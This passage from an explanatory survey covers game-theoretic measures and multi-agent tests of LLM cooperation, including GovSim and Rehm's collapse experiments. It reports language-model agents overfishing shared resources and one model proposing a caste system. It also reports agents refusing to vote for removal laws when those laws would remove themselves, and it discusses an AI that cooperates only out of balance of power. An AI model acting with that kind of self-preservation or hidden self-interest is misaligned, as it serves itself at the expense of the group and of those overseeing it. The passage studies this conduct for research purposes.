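For the Prisoner's Dilemma table above, *s*\* is 3/5. This matches the threshold of *w* = 2/3, because a player who keeps 3/5 of its own payoff and receives 2/5 of its partner's gives the partner's payoff 2/3 as much weight as its own. The investment game about green and blue projects also has an *s*\* of 3/5, because its payoffs are those in this table with 2 added to each. In Willis and colleagues' version, where a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, *s*\* is 3/4.

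They also find a self-interest level of 2/3 for both a stag hunt and Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way but both do worst if neither does. The two games get the same number even though a player in Chicken is tempted to exploit a cooperative partner, while a player in a stag hunt wants protection from an uncooperative one. The stag hunt above, however, has no self-interest level, because the definition requires every act of cooperation to raise the total, and hunting the stag alone lowers it from 4 to 3.

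Comparing the levels of games with different numbers of players can also mislead. Suppose each player either takes 1 point or gives 3 points to be divided among the others. The weight that an agent must put on each other player's points is one-third, however many players there are. But the level falls from 3/4 with two players to 3/5 with three and 1/4 with ten, which makes the dilemma seem much harsher, only because each player has to share its reward with more players. Similarly, the seven-agent public goods game described earlier has a level of 1.6/7, or about 0.23, if we ignore its sanctions. This makes it look far harsher than the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has a level of 0.6, but it requires a weight of only 0.56, compared with 0.67 for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

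Willis and colleagues also define a general self-interest level, which lets players choose whom to pay. If the players stand in a ring and each one's cooperation helps only one neighbour, this level stays at 3/4 regardless of the number of players, because each needs to pay only the neighbour who can help it. Both measures assume rational players, binding contracts and a currency everyone values equally. Neither measures whether the final division is fair.

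Longer games have too many strategies for this kind of calculation. Willis, Du and colleagues therefore estimated the self-interest level by training agents with reinforcement learning in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025). They started with one agent and gradually added others, each maximizing its own reward. They then made the agents share more and more of their rewards, and looked for the point at which the group's total reward was no longer statistically worse than the best they had seen.

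In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back only if some are left on the patch. The average total was 295 when agents kept a third of their rewards and 540 when they kept 0.29, so the estimated level lies between those values. In Clean Up, agents must sometimes stop picking apples to clean a river, and the level is between 0.25 and 0.29. After training with shared rewards, one agent in Clean Up cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the other agents earned.

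A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 points divided among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3 points divided among the other four. Over the whole game, even a selfish agent does better by eating green mushrooms than red ones. It gets fewer points from each green mushroom it eats, but eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and the agent benefits later when the others eat the new green ones. A tester who used the number of green mushrooms eaten as a measure of generosity would therefore be measuring foresight.

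When the agents trained with all five players from the start, they missed this and ate almost nothing but red. With this method, a failure to learn can therefore look like a conflict of interest. In Commons Harvest, seven agents that shared everything still collected less than one agent working alone, so "full cooperation" there means only the best result that training reached.

### One number for a pair of players

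Turner (2021), in *Open problem: how can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal-form games?*, asked for a number that is lowest in constant-sum games and highest in common-payoff games. Rescaling a player's payoffs should not change it, and it should allow player A to be aligned with player B without B being aligned with A. The measures proposed in reply give considerably different results for the two games above.

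| Measure | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the payoffs (−1 to +1) | −0.69 | −0.03 |
| Overlap between the players' best replies (0 to 1) | 1/3 | 1 |
| Ranking of a player's moves by its own and its partner's interest | Opposite | Identical |
| Share of the possible benefit given to the partner (0 to 1) | 0 if both defect, 1 if both cooperate | 0 if both hunt hares, 1 if both hunt the stag |

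In a symmetric game, the correlation between the players' payoffs equals the proportion of payoff variation that comes from the shared part of Kalai and Kalai's split minus the proportion that comes from the opposed part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these proportions are 15% and 85%. Turner objected that a correlation gives equal weight to every outcome, including those that no sensible player would reach. A correlation is also the same in both directions, so it can't describe one-sided alignment.

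To measure overlap, we mark each player's best reply to each of the other's moves and count the cells that both have marked. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the only such cell is mutual defection, so the measure counts this outcome as agreement even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. In the stag hunt the overlap is complete, because the measure ignores each player's doubts about what the partner will do. The comparison of rankings also ignores these doubts, since it assumes that the partner moves second.

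Turner considers the problem solved by Vanessa Kosoy's reply, the last measure in the table. Holding A's strategy fixed, it defines B's alignment with A as

B's effect on A can be scored by where A's payoff falls between the least and the most B could have given A: (A's payoff − the least B could have given A) / (the most B could have given A − the least B could have given A). The score is 0 when B gives A the least it could and 1 when B gives A the most.

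B's own payoffs don't appear in the formula. They matter only if we assume something about how B plays, for example that B makes its best reply. The formula measures how B's choice affects A, not why B made it, so a cautious hunter who takes the hare scores 0, just as a malicious one would. In some zero-sum games, A's equilibrium strategy gives A the same expected payoff whatever B does, so the formula becomes 0/0. Kosoy suggests letting B choose after seeing A's strategy.

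The reply that proposed comparing rankings includes a good argument against inferring alignment from cooperation. Suppose an AI can steal from a person who is too weak to steal back. If the person becomes equally powerful, the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and under some theories of rational choice both would refrain from stealing. In that case the AI stops stealing only because the balance of power has changed, while its aims remain the same.

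Another commenter thought that Turner had the question backwards, because the payoffs already determine how far the players are aligned. On this view, a separate measure makes sense only when the points in the table differ from the players' actual preferences. This is normally the case with AI models, because the tester sets the points without knowing the model's preferences.

### Alignment and capability in delegation games

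In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024), each person, or principal, leaves the decision to an AI agent whose preferences may differ from the person's own. The same moves therefore have two payoff tables, one for the agents and one for the people. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 if it has the motorway to itself and 3 if both take it. On the beach road it scores 2 alone and 0 if both go there. The motorway is better whatever the other car does, so both take it and average 3, although they would average 4 by splitting up. The passengers, whose payoffs are separate, might have preferred the beach road.

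The theory separates alignment from capability, both for single agents and for the group, with four measures between 0 and 1.

- Individual alignment is 1 − ½ × the distance between an agent's payoffs and its principal's, after rescaling both to a standard size.
- Individual capability is (what the agent got − the worst it could have got) / (the best − the worst), given what the others did.
- Collective alignment is 1 − the average distance between each agent's rescaled payoffs and the group's, with more weight on agents that have more at stake.
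- Collective capability is how far the group gets from its worst equilibrium towards the best total available, after allowing for the agents' individual mistakes.

Individual capability has the same form as Kosoy's formula but counts what an agent gets for itself instead of what it gives its partner. Collective alignment is another way of using Kalai and Kalai's split, since in a symmetric two-player game it depends only on how large the opposed part is relative to the payoffs. With the distance Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, collective alignment is 0.08 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.28 for the stag hunt.

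Any one of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed, and high values on some of them do not guarantee a good result. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium can be almost the worst outcome for the principals even when every agent shares its principal's preferences and plays perfectly. This holds even when the agents' preferences are nearly identical, as in the two-part service example. In random games with about ten outcomes, raising any one measure while holding the others at 0.9 improved the principals' results, and alignment made more difference than capability.

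The researchers also tried to recover the measures from limited observations, and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. To judge capability, an observer has to watch the agents both alone and together, and has to know how much better or worse they could have done, even though it may never see those outcomes. However, alignment was easy to estimate only because the simulated observer could see everyone's payoffs, including the agents' own. A tester can't see a language model's payoffs directly and has to infer them from its choices.

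### MAD Chairs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt, both players can do well in the same round. Santos-Lang and Homan (2025), in *MAD Chairs*, propose a test in which that is impossible. All players pick a chair simultaneously, and a player wins only if nobody else picked the same one. There are more players than chairs, and the rounds continue indefinitely. The game is meant to resemble contests over scarce places, such as hospital beds or space on a shop shelf, where people who lose too often can spoil things for the winners. (MAD stands for mutually assured destruction.)

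With five players and four chairs, at most three can win a round, while the other two collide on the remaining chair. Players who choose at random each win about 32% of the time. If they coordinate well, the average rises to 60%. All five share an interest in raising the average but conflict over who loses.

Santos-Lang and Homan recommend a form of turn-taking in which players keep track of favours and those who owe the most lose the next round. They contrast it with a caste system, where the same players lose every round. Another alternative is "gaslighting", in which four players take turns blocking the fifth until he seems unable to learn the rules. Each of the four then wins 75% of the time.

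Each of these arrangements produces three winners per round, so a tester who looked only at the total score would rate them equally. Only turn-taking leaves every player better off than random play. The caste system raises three players' win rate from 32% to 100% and leaves two players with no wins.

Santos-Lang and Homan argue that AI systems that hoard scarce places would be playing badly as well as unfairly. They prove that everyone ends up taking turns if players switch strategies whenever this improves their long-run results and the only strategies are the caste system and turn-taking, a limit they acknowledge. The proof also assumes that once the lowest-ranked player switches, the others will follow, although those at the top of a caste system win every round and would win only 60% of rounds under turn-taking.

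In an informal trial, Santos-Lang and Homan described the five-player game to five models from 2024 and asked each to choose a move for every player. They judged that all five failed. GPT-4o mini and QwQ-32B-Preview didn't even produce the maximum number of winners. Claude 3.5 Sonnet devised a caste system, and DeepSeek-V3 couldn't justify its plan convincingly. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking suggested a fixed rotation, which they reject because it ignores debts. That verdict seems harsh, since a fixed rotation gives all five players equal shares.

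The models were planning for the whole group and had nothing to gain themselves, so the trial tests whether they can find and defend a fair plan. It doesn't show whether they would give up a chair. To test that, the designer could make the model one of the players and start it at the top of a caste system, where it would have to give up two of every five wins to take turns.

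## A shared resource whose collapse ends the game for everyone

In a shared-resource game, all players draw on one stock, such as the fish in a lake. What they leave replenishes the stock, but if it falls below a threshold, it never recovers and nobody can take any more. The stock can represent almost anything, such as the planet's biosphere in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026).

A payoff table shows the immediate result of a move, but the harm from overfishing comes later. Suppose a lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. Five fishers can each take 10 tonnes a month forever, because the 50 tonnes they leave grow back to 100. Taking 11 each looks better for the first three months, but the lake holds 90 tonnes in the second month, 70 in the third and only 30 in the fourth, when the fishers empty it. Each has then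 caught 39 tonnes, compared with 120 in a full year of taking 10.

In a fishing game, the designer gets a clear result because the fish stock either survives or collapses. That result alone doesn't show who caused a collapse, or why the players held back if the stock survived.

### GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation built around this lake. Five agents, all running the same language model, play the fishers for up to twelve months. Each month has three steps.

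- Every agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tonnes. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random, unit by unit, until the lake is empty.
- A "mayor" announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat.
- The remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes. If fewer than 5 tonnes remain, the lake collapses for good.

In a second version, the agents are shepherds who share a pasture, and in a third, they own factories that pollute a river. The mathematics is the same in all three.

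The main measure is the survival rate, the percentage of runs that last all twelve months. Efficiency compares the group's total catch with 600 tonnes, or 50 tonnes a month for twelve months. Piatti and colleagues also recorded how long each run lasted, how equally the agents divided the catch and how often they took more than the sustainable amount. They ran each model five times in each version. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

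| Model | Survival rate, fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average survival (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 3.9 |
| All other models | 0% | 0% | 0% | Under 2 |

GPT-4-turbo preserved the lake in every run and the pasture in none. If these scores measured a stable disposition, changing the story should have made little difference. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents need to keep track of only the fish, whereas the shepherds have to think about both sheep and grass.

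A high survival rate also doesn't show that agents used the resource efficiently. GPT-4o's agents never let the lake's fish stock collapse, but they caught an average of only 71 tonnes each out of a possible 120.

The researchers tested the models on separate skills, with 150 problems for each. One test measured how often a model chose a sustainable amount when deciding alone. Scores on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models, and no model scored above 30%. This suggests that a low survival rate reflects bad planning more than greed. However, strong models tend to be good at many things, so we can't tell from a correlation which skill mattered.

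### Why a selfish fisher would hold back

Suppose four fishers always take 10 tonnes a month. The fifth cares only about its own catch and knows the game lasts twelve months.

| The fifth fisher's plan | Its own catch | Catch of each other fisher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 60 in the first month | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| Take 10 every month | 120 | 120 | 600 |
| Take 10 for eleven months, then 60 | 170 | 120 | 650 |

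The last plan is best for a selfish fisher. Each extra tonne it takes early leaves two tonnes fewer in the lake a month later, and since the other four never take less, it bears the whole loss itself. For eleven months it therefore behaves exactly like a generous fisher, even though it holds back only to protect its own later catch.

The final grab isn't evidence of selfishness either. The other four get their 120 tonnes anyway, and fish left in the lake after the last month are worth nothing to anyone, so an agent that wants the highest total would also take them. (These 50 extra tonnes wouldn't raise GovSim's efficiency score, which stops rising at 600.) A positional player ends up 50 tonnes ahead of each rival whether it empties the lake in the first month or the last, so it has no reason to spare the lake, however well it plans.

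GovSim's agents couldn't have planned to grab more fish in the final month, because their prompts didn't specify which month was the last. The prompts did give each fisher the goal of optimising his income in the long run. An agent that took 10 tonnes was therefore following its instructions, and we can't tell what it would have done without that goal.

A selfish fisher's best plan also depends on the others. If it expects them to empty the lake in the first month, it should catch as much as it can immediately, since waiting would leave it with nothing. As in a stag hunt, restraint requires some trust, and GovSim's agents have to make their first catch before they have communicated. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies agents that share an energy supply, accordingly treats self-defeating over-use as a failure of coordination.

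Forgiving neighbours, by contrast, can make overfishing profitable. Suppose one fisher takes an extra tonne, and all five then share equally the two-tonne cut that the lake needs to recover. The first fisher gains 1 tonne and loses only 0.4. A selfish agent would overfish here, so restraint would give the tester some evidence about an agent's motives.

Piatti and colleagues ran a similar test, adding a newcomer to four agents that had already fished together for three months. The newcomer's prompt said that it just wanted to make money and didn't care whether any fish were left. Across the three versions of the game, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In the fishery, though, every run still lasted twelve months, so a group with an openly selfish member got a perfect survival score. The equality score did reflect the newcomer's effect, falling from 94 to 72 out of 100 across the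 three versions.

### Talk, and "What if everybody did that?"

Piatti and colleagues also removed the group chat for the four models that had survived most often. Over-use of the resource rose by 21% or 22% (the paper gives both figures). When the agents could talk, more than half of their messages were negotiation, and they usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable amount. They used only about 1% of messages to excuse or punish anyone's behaviour. Such an agreement is as useful to a selfish fisher as to a generous one, so the benefit of talking is weak evidence about their motives.

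Another experiment drew on universalization, the idea in moral philosophy that we should judge an action by asking "What if everybody did that?" The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory, saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the stock would shrink the next month. On average, groups survived four months longer and each agent gained 29 more units of the resource. Llama-3-70B had depleted the lake in the first month of every run, but with the added sentence it preserved the lake for the full year every time.

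The sentence gave the agents a moral argument, but it also told them the safe catch, which for a full lake is 10 tonnes each. Silverio (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tried other kinds of social reasoning and found that the benefit came mainly from this number. Prompts with explicit figures consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

GPT-4o-mini is a good example. In the fishery runs by Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse*, each of its five agents took 20 tonnes in the first month, which ended the game. That is exactly a fifth of the lake, so the agents may simply have divided the fish fairly and forgotten about next month. With the added sentence, all five took 10 tonnes every month for a year. (This is also a model that never free-rode in the public goods game.)

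Curvo and colleagues then put different models in the same game. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four running DeepSeek-V3, it overfished in the first month, then cut its catch after the others explained the problem. The lake survived in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, it survived in one run out of three, and with three, it always collapsed in the first month, before any agent could explain the problem. A tester who ranked models by survival would therefore have to report which partners each model had.

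### Newer models and harder lakes

Attempts to repeat the original experiments have mostly succeeded, but newer models do better. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the results, including the advantage of larger models. They also tested models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, which outperformed general-purpose models of similar size. In Curvo and colleagues' fishery, DeepSeek-V3 caught 119 of the possible 120 tonnes per agent without any hint. Silverio found that even a small model, with 14 billion parameters, could preserve the resource.

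The advantage of reasoning models seems to contradict Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who found that reasoning models contributed less than conventional ones. Both results would make sense if reasoning made agents better at pursuing their own payoff, since an agent gains from restraint in the fishery but from free-riding in the public goods game. The two studies used different models, so this is only a guess.

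Success still depends on how the researchers present the task. Curvo and colleagues turned the fishery into a shared house where rubbish accumulates and someone has to remove it. The mathematics stayed the same, but eight of eleven models survived every run, compared with three in the fishery. The researchers suggest that the agents try harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. The agents also talked about taking turns, which they never did when fishing, perhaps because people often arrange household chores that way.

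Even the format of an agent's reasoning can affect the score. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without communication under two sets of instructions. The first told agents to predict the others' moves and respond to them. The second told them to work out whether the task required them to converge, divide the work or take turns, and then to do their own part. The group's total gain was 207 with the first set and 400 with the second. Since the second set practically suggests dividing up a scarce resource, the higher score isn't evidence that the agents cared more about each other.

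In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) made the lake game harsher. Each agent needs 7 units of fish every round, and an agent that can't cover this from its catch or savings is permanently out of the game. In some runs, the agents could also propose laws, written as short programs, and vote on them. Rehm tested each of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times in every condition.

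| Lake's capacity | Some agents last all 12 rounds, no laws | All 12 rounds and nobody starves, no laws | All 12 rounds and nobody starves, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 72.5% | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 20.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

A full lake can supply 50 units a round and the agents need only 35, yet nobody lasted in more than a quarter of the runs without laws. The benefit of laws on the full lake is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. The eight models don't include the strongest of 2026, which may do better.

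### Making restraint mean something

A designer who wants to learn about an agent's motives has to make the agent lose something by showing restraint. One way is to make the other players programmed fishers that always cut their own catch to save the lake. The agent can then take 30 tonnes every month while the other four take 5 each, and the lake stays healthy. If the agent takes only 10, it gives up 20 tonnes a month.

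Another way is to tell the agent that it will leave after the sixth month while the others stay for the full year. A selfish agent takes 10 tonnes a month for five months and then 60 in the sixth, for a total of 110. An agent that keeps to 10 gets only 60 in total but saves the other four a combined 240 tonnes. Here the final catch does distinguish a selfish agent from one that wants the highest total for the group.

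The cost is that the test now rewards sacrifice, which differs from looking for outcomes that benefit everyone. The designer can bring back a win-win outcome by allowing payments. If the other four each give the departing agent 15 tonnes to leave the lake alone, it receives 60, more than the 50 it would have gained from the grab, and each of them still gains 45. (Demanding such a payment looks rather like extortion, so the tester should note who proposed it.)

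Rehm's harshest lake has the same limitation. Once the capacity has fallen to 56, the lake can supply 28 units a round, enough for four agents. Unless the group has savings, it must lose a member. Agents often proposed laws that would remove a member but almost never passed them. In seven of the eight models, agents were less willing to vote for their own removal law when it turned out that it would remove them rather than someone else. Qwen 3.5 122B agents supported their own law 85% of the time when it would remove another agent and 3% of the time when it would remove them. This is fairly direct evidence of self-interest, because either removal would help the lake equally.

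A single added sentence could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. The presentation of the vote also mattered. A removal law passed 8% of the time if the preview named the victim, and 55% if the removal would happen only in a future crisis. When Rehm gave the group a treasury of 100 units, agents in ten of 40 runs wrote laws that kept all five members alive. More of them thus found a win-win outcome when one was achievable.

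Designers can also hide the level of the stock or reveal it only roughly. If the fishers know only that the lake holds between 80 and 100 tonnes, a catch of 10 each may be too much, because from 80 tonnes it would leave 30, which grow back only to 60. A cautious agent would take 8, giving up 2 tonnes if the lake was full. Hiding the level stops agents from relying on a memorised answer, but a collapse could then result from greed, a bad estimate or a willingness to take risks. It also doesn't separate selfish agents from generous ones, since both want the lake to last.

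Hiding the individual catches would help more. Piatti and colleagues included a setting for this in GovSim so that researchers could study trust and deception. If nobody knows who took the extra tonne, the others can't make the culprit bear the whole cut, so an agent gains by overfishing. But honest agents also have less information, so they may overreact to a shortage that nobody intended.

A third possibility is to let the damage reach other players first. GovSim gives all agents the same rights, but *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a version in which one agent may take everything that remains in the pool. That agent can't excuse its greed by saying that the others would have taken the fish. But the more the harm falls on others, the less the players share the common interest that made the game attractive as a test. It seems best to run both versions with the same agents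 and compare how much each agent takes.

### People facing a collective loss

Experiments with people offer another way to make cooperation costly. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes and partly repeats a 2008 study by Milinski and colleagues, in which groups of six tried to prevent a simulated climate disaster. Each person started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they hadn't contributed. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money too, depending on the group.

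An equal share of the target is €20 per person. The table compares the result if everyone pays this with the average result if nobody pays.

| Chance of disaster | Each person keeps if all pay €20 | Each person keeps on average if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

Only the 90% version gives the group a good financial reason to reach the target. Even then, about half of the groups failed. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that people contributed more when the risk was high, but most groups across the experiment missed the target by a small margin. That is the worst possible result, because they had paid nearly the full target amount and could still lose the rest of their money.

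A fisher who leaves a tonne of fish in the lake can catch it later, but a player who pays a euro into the climate fund cannot get it back. If five players pay €24 each, the sixth can pay nothing and keep all €40. Contributing is therefore better evidence of goodwill than restraint in the fishery, though not proof. A selfish player who believes the group will be exactly €20 short without him should pay the €20, because he then keeps €20 for certain instead of €4 on average. As with the stag hunt, the tester needs to know what each player expects the others to do.

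These results show that people often fail too, even with clear rules and real money at stake, so a group of agents that depletes its lake isn't necessarily more selfish than a group of people. Talking helps people as it helps the agents in GovSim, but *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that it didn't change the behaviour of genuine free riders. GPT-4o-mini did change its behaviour after the other fishers explained the problem, which fits a planning mistake better than a settled wish to exploit them.

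People who depend on a real commons usually have rules as well as talk. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that local users had managed themselves, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed farmers to send only as many cows to the shared alpine pasture as they could feed through the winter. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for their fishing spots and moved to the next spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones and anyone who took someone else's spot would meet the person whose turn it was.

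Ostrom found that lasting arrangements shared several features, including clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that users helped to write, monitoring, and penalties that started small and rose with repeated offences. GovSim has perfect monitoring, since the mayor reports every catch accurately, but the only penalty in its standard version is criticism from other agents. Adding fines would make the game more like the commons Ostrom studied and would probably keep more lakes from collapsing. It would also give selfish agents another reason to behave well, so a test of motives would still need some months without monitoring.

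## How a player wins and when the game ends

Many board games declare the player with the most points the winner. A designer who borrows this rule for a test creates a zero-sum game, however many points the players can produce together. Suppose exactly one player wins and each player cares only about winning. If *p*₁ is the first player's chance of winning, *p*₂ the second's and so on, then throughout the game

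*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ = 1

A deal that raised every player's chance would push the sum above 1, so, as in any constant-sum game, there are no win-win outcomes.

For example, suppose three players are tied at 20 points before the last round, and two of them can make a trade that gives one 10 points and the other 12. The player who would get 10 should refuse, because he would go from a one-in-three chance of winning to certain defeat. A tester who counted refused trades would label him uncooperative, although he was only trying to win under the rules. Rewarding second and third place doesn't help if each place has a fixed value, because the values still add up to the same total.

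The rule also changes how players treat risk. The host of a play-money stock market noticed that some players who were slightly behind the leader made wild trades late in the evening. The trades would probably lose them money, but a big loss was no worse for them than a small one.

If a game can end with no winner, the players share an interest in preventing that. If four evenly matched players draw on a resource that has a 40% chance of collapsing, each has a 15% chance of winning, and preventing the collapse raises this to 25%. But a player who is far behind has almost no chance of winning either way, so he has little reason to help prevent it.

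### Games scored by each player's own total

The simplest remedy is to score players by their own totals and name no winner. The game designer mako yass (2024) published a prototype of such a game in *Release*, after arguing for the genre. The genre's name, "cohabitive" games, came from another forum user, who wanted a third category beside competitive and cooperative games. Players share a world and try to do well in it, but they are indifferent to how well the others do. Giving up ten points to make every rival lose twenty can make sense in a competitive game, but it wastes ten points in a cohabitive one.

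According to mako yass, when the player with the most points wins, there is almost no reason to negotiate. Players only offer deals they expect to improve their own chance of winning, so the other player has good reason to suspect a trick. Players also benefit from keeping each other ignorant. When each player has a separate score, they gain by explaining what they need and what they can offer in return. Playtesters of the prototype spent much of their time doing this.

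In the prototype, each player controls two characters on a map of terrain tiles. On each turn, a character can move one space and use special abilities that change the land or affect other characters. Face-up cards show what will earn each player points at the end. One player may score for forests and another for fields, though no tile can be both, and most players lose points for holes in the ground. The game ends after a set number of rounds. The published version, The Game Crafter's *optimal weave 0.1*, is for two to six players and takes 30 to 60 minutes.

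Two players who want different terrain can easily waste the game by turning the same tile from forest to field and back while the holes go unrepaired. They can avoid this by making a contract, which in the prototype can have any terms. A player who breaks a contract loses their pieces and ends with a score of zero. These rules are useful for teaching people to negotiate, but a tester should probably weaken the penalty, because even a completely selfish agent would keep its promises to avoid it.

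One problem in the playtests was that players couldn't tell whether they had done well, because some goals were harder than others and conditions varied between sessions. One suggestion was to set target scores that players could reach only by cooperating. Another was to run two tables with identical goals, so that players could compare themselves with their counterparts at the other table, whom they couldn't harm. The second idea suits AI testing because a tester can put many agents through the same situation.

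Many players also assumed that the highest score won, even after hearing otherwise. Language models may do the same, since their training data includes a great deal of text about ordinary games. *DSGBench* (2025), a benchmark built from strategy games, guards against this in its prompt for Welfare Diplomacy (described below). The prompt tells the model to maximize its own points and explains that this is different from trying to have the most points.

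Some readers objected that the proposal underestimated how much cooperation zero-sum games contain, especially in alliances against the leader. Others named existing games that come close to what it proposed. In the bean-trading card game *Bohnanza*, one player found that the kindest person at the table tended to win because others wanted to trade with them, so kind play in that game is weak evidence of a kind disposition. A reader of the prototype's manual complained that it didn't say how far a character could move or when players could make contracts. The designer had deliberately left some gaps for other developers to fill, but two testers who filled them differently would be running different tests.

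The most important objection for a tester is that games scored this way can still end in heavy fighting. The example given was the war game *Risk*, with each player's score being the number of armies they have after ten rounds. Suppose two neighbours have 10 armies each. If neither attacks, both keep their 10. A surprise attack leaves the attacker with 13 and the victim with 2, and if both attack, each ends up with 6. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the neighbour does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the discussion, mako yass agreed that stable coexistence requires defence to be stronger than attack, or growth to bring diminishing returns.

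The risk of a destructive war makes the game a better test of motives. If defence were so strong that attackers always lost armies, a selfish agent would keep the peace too, and peaceful play would not distinguish it from a cooperative one. Because each player is scored on its own total, both do better in peace than in war, but they still have to choose peace.

### Four ways to end a game

| Ending | Who can succeed | Best plan for a selfish player | What peaceful play suggests |
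|---|---|---|---|
| First to reach a target | One player | Race, and hold back the leader | Very little, since alliances are temporary |
| Last survivor | One player | Make allies, then eliminate them | Very little, since betrayal may just come later |
| Own score after a fixed time | Everyone | Take any deal that pays, and grab what is safe to grab | Goodwill, if attacking would have paid |
| Survival of all to a set time | Everyone or nobody | Protect the weakest player | Skill, since selfish and generous players have the same goal |

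In a race to 100 points, if one player has 90 and the other has 60, a trade worth 10 points to each ends the game, so the player with 60 has to refuse. The designer could instead let everyone who reaches 100 before a deadline succeed, so that both players can win again. But a player who already has 100 points has no use for more, so giving points away requires little sacrifice and shows little about the player's motives.

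A last-survivor rule encourages even more hostility, because each player gains whenever another is eliminated. In So Long Sucker, players form alliances but only one player can win, so even the most loyal partners must eventually break their alliance.

If the game requires everyone to survive and counts nothing else, it is a common-payoff game. A designer can restore mixed motives by giving each player a score that counts only if the whole group survives. Each player then wants the group to survive but would prefer that others make the sacrifices. One reader of the cohabitive proposal recalled this mix of motives in the video game *Legend of Zelda: Four Swords*. Four players had to finish a level together while competing for gems, and the danger of failing the level limited how much they sabotaged each other.

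### When the players know the last round

When each player is scored on their own total, the game needs a stopping point. The game's horizon is the number of rounds it lasts and whether the players know that number. A known last round creates a difficulty because players can work backwards from it, a method called backward induction.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves the result for a donation game, in which a donor can give up money to benefit someone else. In the last round, a selfish donor keeps the money because there is no later round in which the gift could bring a reward. Since nobody will give in the last round, a gift in the second-to-last round can't earn a reward either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so selfish players who all reason this way never give anything.

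The argument assumes that every player is selfish and knows that the others are too. But a selfish agent has good reason to cooperate if its partner plays tit-for-tat. The table shows what the agent would earn over ten rounds with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier.

| Plan against tit-for-tat | Points over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Defect every round | 14 |
| Cooperate every round | 30 |
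| Cooperate for nine rounds, then defect | 32 |

The most profitable plan involves cooperating 90% of the time. A tester who looked only at the average would see almost no difference between a selfish agent and one that cooperated throughout. The last round does separate them, because defecting there gains the agent 2 points and costs its partner 3. (In the last month of the fishery, by contrast, taking the remaining fish cost nobody anything.)

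Designers can remove the known last round by ending the game at random. Let *d* be the probability that another round follows, *T* the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation and *P* the payoff for mutual defection. As in the earlier calculation for grim trigger, a defector gains *T* − *R* once and then loses *R* − *P* in every later round. Cooperation backed by permanent retaliation therefore holds if

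*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

For payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 0.5. A selfish player who understands the game will not keep up mutual cooperation below it. Above it, such a player may cooperate but doesn't have to, since mutual defection remains an equilibrium. A tester should therefore try values both above and below the threshold. If cooperation collapses below it, the player was probably cooperating because it had calculated that doing so would increase its own payoff.

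An agent that cooperates equally at every *d* is harder to interpret, because it may be generous or may have ignored *d*. The tester could check with a choice that affects nobody else, such as an offer in which the agent gives up 2 points now and receives 1 point in each later round. The offer is worth accepting only if *d* is above 2/3. An agent that accepts at 0.9 and declines at 0.25 evidently understands what *d* means, so its steady cooperation in the other game is better evidence of goodwill.

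### How people respond to the horizon

Pedro Dal Bó tested this with people in 2005. Some played Prisoner's Dilemmas that continued with a given probability after each round, and others played a fixed number of rounds. He matched the two kinds of game for average length. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) gives his results and repeats the design with language models.

| Average number of rounds | Cooperation with a random end | Cooperation with a known end |
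|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 27.4% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 37.6% | 21.4% |
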